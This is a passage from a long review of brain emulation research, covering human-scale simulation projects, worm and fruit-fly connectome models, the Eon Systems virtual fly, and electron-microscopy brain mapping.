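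A model that fits into memory can still run slower than normal speed. Most such programs update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second. A processor whose memory was full would have to read all 288 gigabytes for each update, or nearly 3,000 terabytes a second, which is far more than its memory can deliver. Spikes must also travel between processors over links that are even slower than the memory.

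One remedy is to update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude, and it would also reduce the traffic. The reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at once. The method is harder to apply to the detailed neurons, whose voltages change continuously, though it can still work for their synapses.

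These figures make emulation look much easier than the roadmap did, mainly because the models are simpler. Level 5 in the roadmap has about 10,000 compartments per neuron and needs 10²² operations a second, roughly 30,000 times as many as the five-compartment model needs. Neither of the 2025 models includes glia or the chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave. They also lack long-term changes in synapses, so they couldn't form new memories. The estimates also exclude the computing needed to fit a model to data before it can run, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable figures for that.

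Even so, computing is closer to what a human-scale model needs than scanning or translation is. An AI company can already build a cluster large enough for the five-compartment model. But the model would need realistic values for its connections and neurons, and the best single-cell recordings cover about a million neurons in a mouse, around 1% of its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. They also think it is still an open question how much detail an emulation needs, and their proposal for settling it is close to the one from 2008. They would collect complete data on worms, flies and young zebrafish, and find out which details emulations of these animals can do without.

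## The projects to simulate a human brain, 2005–2026

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, thought a laboratory could start building a brain long before it had complete data. In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project with IBM, which supplied a supercomputer. The project would model a small piece of rat cortex, the brain's outer layer, and use general rules to fill in the missing data. Markram planned to extend the method to a whole rodent brain and then to a human one.

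At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, Markram said of simulating a human brain that "we can do it within 10 years", and promised to send a hologram to address the conference if he succeeded. By 2011 he was aiming to simulate a rat brain in 2014 and a human brain in 2023. Ten years after the talk, his project had no working model of a whole mouse brain at the level of detail he had in mind, let alone a human one.

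### The Human Brain Project

In January 2013 the European Commission chose a much larger proposal of Markram's, the Human Brain Project, as one of two research "flagships". It was planned to cost about €1 billion over ten years, with roughly half coming from the European Union. The public aim was to simulate the human brain, but the formal plan was broader. Scientists at more than a hundred institutions would build shared systems for pooling neuroscience data, running simulations, comparing medical records and designing brain-like chips and robots. The project could therefore produce useful databases and chips even if it had no chance of simulating a brain.

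In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, which several hundred more later signed. The immediate cause was a plan for the project's second phase that dropped most of its research on cognition, meaning how brains produce perception, memory and decisions. The signatories argued that the project had become too narrow, was not managed openly enough and ran a serious risk of missing its goals. They asked for an independent review. If the Commission refused, they wanted it to spend the money on grants to individual researchers, and they threatened to boycott the partner projects that were supposed to supply much of the funding. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, told the Guardian that trying to build a large-scale simulation of the human brain was "radically premature".

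The project's leaders replied that they were mainly building technology, that other programmes already paid for ordinary neuroscience, and that cognitive research could continue in the partner projects. They also complained, reasonably, that thousands of laboratories were publishing measurements of different cells in different animals while hardly anyone was trying to fit the results together. Building a simulation requires fitting them together and shows which measurements are missing. That is a reason to build models in general, but not a reason to expect a model of a human brain by 2023.

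Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, led a mediation between the two sides. His committee reported in March 2015 and largely agreed with the critics. It found that the project had raised unrealistic expectations, and that people who decided how to spend the money also received it. Some of the scientists it consulted thought simulating a whole mouse or human brain was impossible in principle, or at least within ten years, while others thought the tools were worth building anyway. The project replaced the three-man committee that had run it, which included Markram. It also brought back cognitive research and made shared tools its main aim.

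The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, after spending about €600 million, some €400 million of it from the EU. Its researchers produced a detailed atlas of human brain regions, two large machines built from brain-inspired chips, and EBRAINS, an online collection of data and software that is still running, but they did not simulate a human brain cell by cell.

One of the more useful results came from much coarser models. Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille models an epilepsy patient's brain with each region as a single unit, and uses the patient's scans to set the connections between regions. Surgeons trying to find where seizures start can compare the model with electrode recordings. These models have no individual neurons and are close to level 3 of the roadmap's levels of detail.

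The project stopped seriously trying to simulate a brain in 2015, so its outcome doesn't quite prove the critics right about simulation. Blue Brain is a better test, since it kept its original aim and its separate Swiss funding until it closed in December 2024. Its largest detailed model covered part of a rat's cortex and had 4.2 million neurons, while a human brain has about 20,000 times as many.

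### The reconstruction of a piece of rat cortex

Blue Brain's best-known result appeared in October 2015, ten years after the project began. Markram and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, described a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex from a young rat. They built it like this:

1. They counted cells in stained tissue and concluded that the volume should hold about 31,000 neurons.
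2. They sorted neurons that they had recorded and stained over two decades into 55 types by shape and position, and into 207 types when they also considered how each cell fired.
3. For each type, a program adjusted the ion channels of a model neuron until it fired like the recorded ones.
4. Software placed the model neurons in the volume and found every point where an axon, the branch that carries a neuron's output, ran close to another neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive input.
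5. There were far more of these points than a real cortex has synapses. The software deleted most of them, until the rest matched the measured density of synapses along an axon and the measured number of synapses between connected pairs. About 37 million remained.
6. The team had measured the behaviour of synapses for only a small fraction of the roughly 1,900 possible kinds of connection between cell types. It gave the others values based on similar kinds.

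The cell shapes, firing patterns and densities therefore came from measurements, while the software generated nearly all of the wiring and most of the synaptic properties from rules. No rat ever had this particular set of connections, and a second run would produce a different set with the same statistics.

The team then ran the model and compared its activity with experiments they had not used to build it. In the model, as in real cortex, some neurons fired in step with their neighbours and others fired independently. Activity also changed from synchronised bursts to irregular firing when the researchers lowered the calcium concentration. Although they had to choose the calcium level and the amount of background excitation, they had not adjusted the wiring to get these results, which makes the agreement more impressive than a fitted curve would be. It suggests that the statistics of cell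 types and connections are enough to produce some broad features of cortical activity, which was not obvious beforehand.

A simulation's match to recorded activity is weak evidence that its individual parameter values are right. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Hundreds of thousands of versions with very different synapses and ion channels produced a realistic rhythm. Matching the output therefore can't identify the parameters of a three-neuron circuit, let alone those of a simulation with 31,000 neurons.

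The wiring rule was also open to doubt. A few months earlier, Kasthuri and colleagues (2015), in *Saturated Reconstruction of a Volume of Neocortex*, had traced every connection in a tiny piece of mouse cortex and found that proximity alone doesn't predict whether two neurons form a synapse. Blue Brain's rule used more than proximity, since the deletions in step 5 followed measured numbers, but those numbers constrain how many synapses there are much more than which neurons they join. An animal presumably stores much of what it has learned in which neurons are connected and how strong their synapses are.

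Markram's team called the model a first draft and listed what it left out, including glia, blood vessels and the changes in synapses through learning. Markram defended the method by arguing that measuring all 1,900 kinds of connection one at a time would take far too long, so researchers should measure some, predict the others and test a sample of the predictions. This is a sensible way to study a typical piece of cortex, but it can't reproduce a particular brain, because a model built this way is an average, however large it is.

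### Neuron counts and the IBM dispute

Markram himself had objected strongly when another group treated a simulation's size as evidence of its realism. In November 2009, IBM announced a simulation that exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. Dharmendra Modha's group had simulated 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses on a supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, running hundreds of times slower than real time. The work won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing.

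Markram wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, copied it to journalists, and called the announcement a "hoax". He complained that the simulated neurons were points without branches and that the synapses were trivially simple. He said the simulation was "light years" from a cat's brain and thought it did not match even an ant's.

IBM could defend the literal wording, because Modha's paper claimed only to match the *scale* of a cat's cortex. His group was also trying to design new kinds of computer, for which a large network of simple neurons is a reasonable test. But the announcement was easy to misread, and many newspaper readers came away believing that IBM had simulated a cat's brain.

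Neuron count is a poor measure of progress toward simulating a human brain, because a simulation passed the brain's count in 2005. That year Eugene Izhikevich, then at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, simulated 100 billion simplified neurons on a cluster of 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. He could not store the nearly 10¹⁵ synapses, so his program regenerated the same random wiring at every step. In 2012 IBM simulated 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as a person has.

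### Fudan and Fugaku

The Fudan University simulation of 2024 had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that it ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. At that speed, the run would have taken about ten hours.

The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain. MRI can estimate the paths of large bundles of nerve fibres, but a one-millimetre cube of a scan has about a million times the volume of a cell ten micrometres across. The scan can suggest that two regions are strongly connected, but the modellers have to guess which of the millions of neurons in each region connect to which.

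They also had to reduce the number of synapses to about 600 per neuron, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. Making each synapse stronger can restore the average input to a neuron, but not how much the input varies. If the inputs are independent, the size of their random fluctuations relative to the average is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs. With five to ten times fewer synapses, the fluctuations are 2.2 to 3.2 times as large. A neuron fires when its input crosses a threshold, so larger fluctuations can change when it fires, and the modellers have to adjust something else to compensate.

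More computers would allow a simulation to include the missing synapses, but they would not supply the missing measurements. Schons estimates that even a simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 parameters, so a model of a human brain would have at least 8.6 trillion. Recording every neuron in the brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion data points a second. The million-neuron recordings from mice sample each cell about 20 times a second, so they produce about 860,000 times fewer data points a second.

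A team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions chose to simulate fewer neurons in more detail. In 2025 it simulated a mouse's cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model had nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to SciTechDaily. It tracks electrical signals along the neurons' branches.

The biological details came from two Allen Institute collections, one describing cell types and the other connections between brain areas. Both combine data from many mice, so the model is a composite, like Blue Brain's rat cortex. SciTechDaily wrote that the digital brain "behaves like a real one", but reported no comparison with recordings from an animal. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the team's leaders, called it "only the first step". His colleague Anton Arkhipov described it as a technical milestone showing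 that much larger models were achievable, which is fair as a claim about computing.

The table compares the main runs. The figures for synapses are averages.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Type of neuron | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Nearly 10,000 | Point | Random |
| IBM "cat-scale", 2009 | 1.6 billion | 5,500 | Point | Statistics of cortex |
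| Blue Brain, 2015 | 31,000 | 1,200 | Branched | Cell shapes and measured densities |
| Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 600 | Point | MRI of one person |
| Fugaku, 2025 | Nearly 10 million | 2,600 | Branched | Pooled data from many mice |

The oldest of these runs also simulated the most neurons. Over the twenty years, later runs modeled neurons in more detail and made better use of biological data, but none took its wiring from a synapse-by-synapse map of one brain.

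### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced another attempt to model the human brain, using a method that needs no wiring diagram. Mesa (2026) reported in *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* that researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford would not disclose the amount.

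The researchers will use the recordings to train a foundation model, a large neural network that learns from broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks. Given what a person sees, hears and is trying to do, the model should predict the activity that a scanner would measure. Its artificial neurons don't stand for particular cells, and its connections don't follow those of a brain, so even if its predictions were perfect, it would be a simulation and not an emulation.

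Stanford University's *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (2025) describes an earlier model that another Stanford group built with this approach. Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained it on more than 900 minutes of activity recorded from the visual cortex of eight mice watching action films. The model predicted how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos and still images. It could also infer some anatomical features of the neurons, although it had learned only from their activity.

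Tolias's team could record individual neurons, which the new project can't do in healthy people. It will instead combine two scanners that work from outside the skull. One, a powerful MRI machine, shows where activity occurs but is poor at timing it (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*). The other, a helmet, detects the magnetic fields of active neurons to the millisecond but is poor at locating their source. On 11 November the new project's team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

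The boldest claim in the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) is what it calls the super-resolution hypothesis. The researchers propose that a model that has to match both kinds of recording and the person's behaviour will produce a finer picture of brain activity than either scanner provides, comparable to recordings from inside the skull. This could work to the extent that brains are regular enough for coarse signals to constrain fine ones. But a cubic millimetre of cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons, and if two neighbours swapped their firing patterns, neither scanner would be likely to detect the change. The team plans to test its models on conditions and outside datasets left out of training, and to compare them with simpler models. Testing the super-resolution hypothesis itself would require recordings from electrodes inside human brains.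 Some epilepsy patients already have such electrodes for medical reasons.

Stanford plans to collect about 140 hours of scans per person, far more than Meta used for TRIBE v2, a similar model. TRIBE v2 learned from just over 1,000 hours of MRI scans of 720 people, according to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*, or less than an hour and a half per person on average. Meta's model was still improving as its developers added data, which is the main reason to think that more scanning will help.

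Mesa reported that questions remained about whether the Stanford project was feasible and scientifically useful. More broadly, The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) found neuroscientists divided over whether predicting a brain helps anyone understand it. *Why neural foundation models work*, also in The Transmitter, raises the worry that a model with so many parameters may never yield a short explanation like the one Newton's laws give of a spinning chair. It also questions whether researchers can combine recordings of the whole brain across many behaviours, as most results so far cover one region or one sort of task. Stanford's planned ten rounds of experiments, each adding a new area of mental life, will test whether they can.

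The objection in The Transmitter's *Trading places* matters more for medicine. To learn what causes what in a system, researchers have to interfere with its parts as well as record them. Suppose two brain regions always become active together. One may drive the other, or a third region may drive both. A model can predict the recordings equally well either way. Daniel Yamins, one of the project's scientists, told Chan that he wants to know where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. Stimulating the first region will change the second if the first drives it, but may not if a third region drives both. Researchers may not be able to tell which is true from hours of scans of people watching films.

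## Attempts to run a worm and a fly from their wiring, 1986–2026

Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, so a simulation of the worm doesn't have to make up most of its wiring, as a simulation of a human brain does. They traced the neurons by hand, with coloured pens on printed micrographs, and the map took 15 years, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, where current flows directly from one cell to the next. An ordinary computer can easily run 302 model neurons, so neither scanning nor computing power explains why the worm still has no faithful emulation.

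### OpenWorm, Nemaload and BAAIWorm

OpenWorm, an international collaboration that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm in software. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. A 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, explains how the project connected a program that simulates neurons to one that simulates a soft body in fluid. Some press coverage suggested far more than the project had achieved. *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (Asterisk, 2025) cites a 2013 Atlantic story headed "Is This Virtual Worm the First Sign of the Singularity?"

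The virtual worm could crawl, but it couldn't look for food, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. Its builders had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane, so they inferred the rest from other species. In the 2018 version, the neurons drove the muscles but received no sensory feedback from the body.

OpenWorm relied largely on data from dead worms, but David Dalrymple, then at MIT, wanted data from living ones. His project, Nemaload, was to use optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. An automated device would disturb the worm's nervous system thousands of times and record its responses.

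In a 2011 comment on the LessWrong forum, Dalrymple wrote that he expected to finish in two or three years and would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. According to a later LessWrong post, *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, when someone asked him for a formal forecast, he gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance that one would exist by 1 January 2020. He admitted that as a disciple of Kurzweil he was prone to naming ridiculously early dates.

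A forecast made with 99.8% confidence should be wrong about one time in 500. Dalrymple abandoned Nemaload, and Asterisk still counted worm simulation as an open problem in 2025. One difficulty was keeping track of which neuron is which, because a worm bends constantly as it moves. No other laboratory took up the idea, which Dalrymple later attributed mostly to academic careers, though he said he couldn't be sure.

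The Chinese model BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added the sensory feedback that OpenWorm lacked. Its virtual worm senses an attractive chemical, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and its movement changes what it senses next. The worm crawls towards the source in a realistic zigzag. Its neurons are far more detailed than those in most large simulations, with compartments less than two micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel.

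But the model has only 136 neurons, 45% of the worm's total, and the team had electrical recordings to check just five. It assigned properties to the others by functional group. It then used an optimisation program to adjust the synapses until the activity of pairs of model neurons was correlated roughly as it is in recordings. The model's correlations still typically differ from the recorded ones by about 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the team tuned the synapses to produce this match, it isn't an independent test of them. Removing the synapses or gap junctions disrupts the model's forward movement, so the wiring does contribute to it, but many other sets of synaptic strengths might work just as well.

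Other modellers have included more neurons or less biological detail. The modWorm software, presented in *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, uses the complete connectome and reproduces crawling forwards and backwards in response to stimulation. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues instead trained general-purpose neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, with no biological model. Their networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If accuracy keeps improving with data at the same rate, extending that to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the result would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

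### What the map leaves out

A wiring map doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, and knowing the transmitter isn't always enough to tell. The worm's sensory neuron AFD, for instance, has the chemical machinery to inhibit its partner AIY but excites it instead, because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule.

The strength of a connection is uncertain too. Modellers usually estimate it from the number or size of its synapses, but it also depends on the receptors in the receiving cell and on what the animal has learned. Wiring also varies between individuals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. The 1986 map combined images from several animals, so even a perfect model of it would not match any individual worm.

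A simulation also depends on the properties of each cell. Only a few of the worm's neurons seem to fire spikes. Most respond in a graded way that depends on which ion channels they have. To measure these responses directly, researchers have to cut open an immobilised worm and record from one or very few cells at a time.

Many signals don't use synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 pairs of a peptide and a receptor that responds to it. These molecules can spread through the tissue and act on cells that aren't wired to the sender. They and other neuromodulators, such as dopamine, can also change how a whole circuit behaves. The Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant credits Eve Marder with the classic demonstration that such chemicals can make the same lobster circuit produce quite different behaviour.

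A wiring map also shows the nervous system at only one moment. Worms learn to approach smells they associate with food, so something in their nervous system changes. To reproduce this learning, a model needs the rules by which each connection strengthens or weakens, and a single map of a dead animal can't provide them.

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence of how much these omissions matter in practice. It reports an experiment close to the one Dalrymple had proposed twelve years earlier. The researchers stimulated single neurons with light, one every 30 seconds, and recorded the responses of the others. Combining results from 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

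They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring map, taking synaptic strengths from anatomy and inferring their signs from gene activity. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more. But over all pairs, *R*² was below zero, meaning the predictions were less accurate than assigning every pair the same average response. Many directly wired pairs showed no reliable response, and some pairs responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response.

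The team then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements instead of guessing them, while allowing only connections that were on the map. The agreement improved but remained poor. Agreement was also somewhat better, though still poor, in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides and related chemicals in the normal way. This suggests that signalling outside synapses accounts for part of the mismatch. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second.

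The worms in the experiment were immobilised and genetically altered in a way that made them less active than normal, and the simulation used simplified assumptions about timing. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the measurements or the simulation rather than from missing connections. Still, the result undermines the hope that a complete wiring diagram and fitted synapses would be enough to simulate the worm. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still uses a model with no signalling outside synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides.

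### Inferring the rules from behaviour

Modellers might not be able to recover the missing parameters even by watching the animal for a very long time. Turing gave a reason for doubt in his 1950 paper, while answering the argument that people can't be machines because nobody can find a complete set of rules for their behaviour. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a 16-digit number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried. Trying every number at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years, so a thousand years of questions would cover fewer than two in a million.

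Neuroscientists are better off than Turing's imagined questioner, because they can look inside the brain, and neurons follow physical laws that don't change arbitrarily from one input to the next. But recordings of activity may still not be enough to work out the underlying parameters, because very different parameters can produce the same activity, as in the crab-stomach simulations described earlier.

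Interfering with the circuit helps distinguish between models of it. Two models that produce the same undisturbed activity may predict different effects from silencing a particular neuron, so silencing it in the animal can rule one of them out. In 2023 a group of neuroscientists proposed interfering systematically with every neuron in the worm, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

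### The fly-brain model of 2024

The most convincing evidence that a wiring map can predict something useful came from the fruit fly, although it has far more neurons than the worm and biologists know much less about most of them individually. In 2024, FlyWire, a project in which hundreds of researchers and volunteers corrected neuron tracings made by software, published a map of an adult female fly's brain with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

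Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of that map, with 127,400 neurons, into a running model. It works like this:

1. Every neuron follows the same two equations, with time in milliseconds. Its voltage *v* rests at −52 millivolts (mV), and its recent input *g* pushes the voltage away from rest:

 *dv*/*dt* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20,  *dg*/*dt* = −*g* / 5

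2. When the voltage reaches −45 mV, the neuron spikes, returns to −52 mV and can't spike again for 2.2 milliseconds.
3. Each spike changes *g* in the neurons it reaches by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two cells. The change is positive if the sender is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory.
4. The sign depends on the transmitter, which software predicts from the microscope images. The model treats neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory.
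5. The only free parameter is the 0.275. The team chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a certain feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate.

Suppose one neuron has 100 synapses onto another. A single spike from the first adds 27.5 mV to the second's *g*, but *g* fades so quickly that the second neuron's voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, short of the 7 mV it needs to fire. Two spikes a few milliseconds apart would make it fire. For a single spike to be enough, the first neuron would need about 160 synapses onto the second.

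The first test was a reflex. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the feeding tube on its head. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the base of the tube. The researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and activity spread through at most a few hundred cells and reached MN9. They then shuffled the connection weights, keeping their distribution the same. MN9 responded in every run with the real weights, but in only one of 100 shuffled versions. Because the team had tuned the free parameter on this reflex, the response itself proves little. The failure of the other 99 shuffled versions is better evidence, since it shows that the pattern of connections matters.

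The tests in live flies are even stronger evidence. The team could activate 106 of the mapped neuron types with light in real flies, and used the model to predict which ones would make the proboscis extend. The model predicted that 11 would, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 also produced some extension, so the model was right about 101 of the 106. That score is less impressive than it looks, because always predicting "no extension" would have been right about 92. But that approach would have missed all 14 types that cause extension, and the model identified 10 of them.

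Some of the predictions were new. Biologists had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. When the researchers activated the neurons in real flies, the flies responded less to weak sugar but still fed on strong sugar.

Another result came from the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings confirmed this, even though the wiring map alone might suggest that both would. The simulation suggests that three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, but the team has not tested that explanation in flies.

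The experiments agreed with 91% of the 164 predictions the team could test. Without the 106 cell types in the activation screen, where most answers were "no", the figure was 84%. These percentages apply to specific predictions about feeding and grooming, and don't measure how much of a fly's brain or behaviour the model captures.

Every model neuron is silent unless something excites it, whereas many real neurons are active all the time. The model therefore failed to predict the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which may trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In a real fly, silencing an active inhibitory neuron can let the cells it was suppressing fire, but in the model that neuron is already silent. The model also made a wrong prediction about a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides.

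Making every synapse 30% stronger or weaker lowered the accuracy only to between 85 and 88%. Switching glutamate from inhibitory to excitatory did more damage. Bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-positive rate in the activation screen rose from 1% to 16%. For these reflexes, at least, knowing whether a connection excites or inhibits matters more than knowing its exact strength.

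Shiu and colleagues expected their model to do badly where neuromodulation or constant background activity is important. This and the choice of test may partly explain why a crude model does better in the fly than in the worm. Shiu's team mostly tested whether specific cells in two well-studied reflexes would respond, while Randi's team compared response sizes across most of the worm's head, so the fly's higher score doesn't show that its whole brain is easier to predict.

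### Eon Systems' "upload"

On 7 March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean itself and ate. The company described it as the first brain upload with multiple behaviours, and the next day announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), appeared on 10 March and made much more modest claims. Philip Shiu, the lead author of the 2024 model and a co-author of Zanichelli's report, was on the Eon team.

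The company had connected Shiu's existing brain model to NeuroMechFly, a published body model with 87 joints that runs in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads a few of its output neurons. It converts their activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom", which the body carries out.

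| Behaviour | What came from the map | What the engineers added |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and turning | Paths to a few neurons linked to speed and steering | The leg movements, and how much each neuron affects speed or direction |
| Grooming | The path from touch neurons in the antennae to neurons that trigger grooming | The effect of virtual dust on the touch neurons, and the movements of the forelegs |
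| Feeding | The path from taste neurons to MN9 | The firing rate for a given taste, and how MN9's activity triggers feeding |
| Vision | The wiring of a separate model of the visual system | Parameters trained on a visual task, with little effect on what the fly does |

The leg movements are the biggest addition. In a living fly, a nerve cord of about 15,000 neurons turns commands from the brain into coordinated steps. Eon's fly has no nerve cord and instead uses controllers trained to imitate recordings of real flies walking, so the brain model supplies little more than a speed and a direction.

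Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that such a body can hide the brain model's mistakes, because the controller smooths out a badly timed signal and still produces a neat step. The environment may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment. A script with three rules (groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar, otherwise walk towards the food) could produce much the same video. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants evaluators to check whether activity inside the model matches activity inside a fly.

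Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington made the same point in *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe et al., 2026). They joined a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. They connected the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial network to convert the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual body walked very much like a fly. The trained network had learned the instructions for walking. The worm's wiring can't have contained them, because worms have no legs and have fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs.

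This doesn't show that Eon's brain model is equally meaningless. Eon chose its input and output neurons from experiments on flies, and the paths between them had passed many of Shiu's tests. But the evidence for the model comes from those tests. The video adds very little because, as Brunton and colleagues point out, a model can reproduce behaviour accurately without being faithful to the biology.

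Eon Systems concedes most of this. It calls the visual activity "decorative" and says its engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. The demonstration uses only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and largely leaves out hunger, hormones and learning. The company also warns against treating it as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, defended the word "upload" by arguing that uploading comes in degrees. By that definition, though, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body.

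Troitsky Variant reports that Eon had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the combined system by mid-October 2026. The newspaper also traced two accuracy figures that had spread with the story, 91% to Shiu's score for testable predictions and 95% to Eon's announcements. The 95% figure isn't in Shiu's paper. It may refer to the activation screen, since 101 out of 106 is 95%, but that screen tested only one movement.

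Eon's next goal is a mouse brain, which is far larger than a fly's and has no complete synapse-level map. The company raised $3.5 million in its first major funding round in December 2025. Dalrymple had given himself two or three years for the worm, which has only 302 neurons and had already been mapped.

### A test for a small animal

There is no agreed standard for a successful emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that go beyond predicting activity and include behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference. Carboncopies Foundation adds that an upload should carry the memories of an individual. Both demands could be met in a worm, with an experiment along these lines:

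1. Train some worms to approach a smell and leave others untrained. Record each worm's neurons while stimulating them one at a time, then preserve the animal and map its synapses and important molecules.
2. Build a model of each worm, and set its parameters without using the tests of memory or a held-back share of the recordings.
3. Predict the held-back responses, including those between neurons with no direct connection, and the effects of silencing neurons. The errors should be no larger than the variation between repeated trials in the same worm.
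4. Put each model in a virtual body whose muscles and senses match measurements from real worms, with no ready-made program for crawling. It should behave like a worm in situations that played no part in building it.
5. Check that the models of trained worms approach the smell and the others don't, and that scrambling the connections destroys these abilities.

The fourth step would rule out the possibility that the body, rather than the brain, was producing the behavior. The fifth would distinguish a copy of one animal from a model of the species. A fly would be a harder test because it has a richer memory and far more neurons to record.

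No laboratory has the data for this yet. Recordings from a single worm typically cover about half of its neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that datasets combining activity and wiring from the same individual are exceptionally rare in any species. Where such datasets exist, their wiring maps often lack the molecular information needed to set a model's parameters.

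## Scanning brains at the scale of synapses, 2013–2026

An emulation of the kind Sandberg and Bostrom described has to start from a wiring map, although a map alone was not enough to emulate a worm. In 2013 the worm was the only animal whose nervous system biologists had mapped completely at the scale of synapses. By 2026 they had also mapped the brains of two adult flies and scanned about a cubic millimetre each of mouse and human cortex.

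### From a brain to a wiring map

A light microscope can't separate objects much closer together than 200 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and many structures in the brain are 10 or 20 times smaller. Most mapping projects therefore use electron microscopy, which is imaging with electrons. The process has six steps:

1. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals that lock its molecules in place, stain it with heavy metals so that cell membranes show up, and embed it in hard resin.
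2. A machine with a diamond knife cuts the resin into sections tens of nanometres thick.
3. Electron microscopes photograph each section as a mosaic of small tiles.
4. Software aligns the tiles and sections, correcting for folds, stretches and gaps.
5. More software does the segmentation, which means tracing each neuron from one section to the next.
6. People proofread the tracing, often with further software to help them.

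*Structure and function of axo-axonic inhibition* gives typical numbers for a block of mouse cortex measuring 250 by 140 by 90 micrometres, only a three-hundredth of a cubic millimetre. With sections 40 nm thick and pixels 3.58 nm across, the image of the block contains about 6 trillion pixels.

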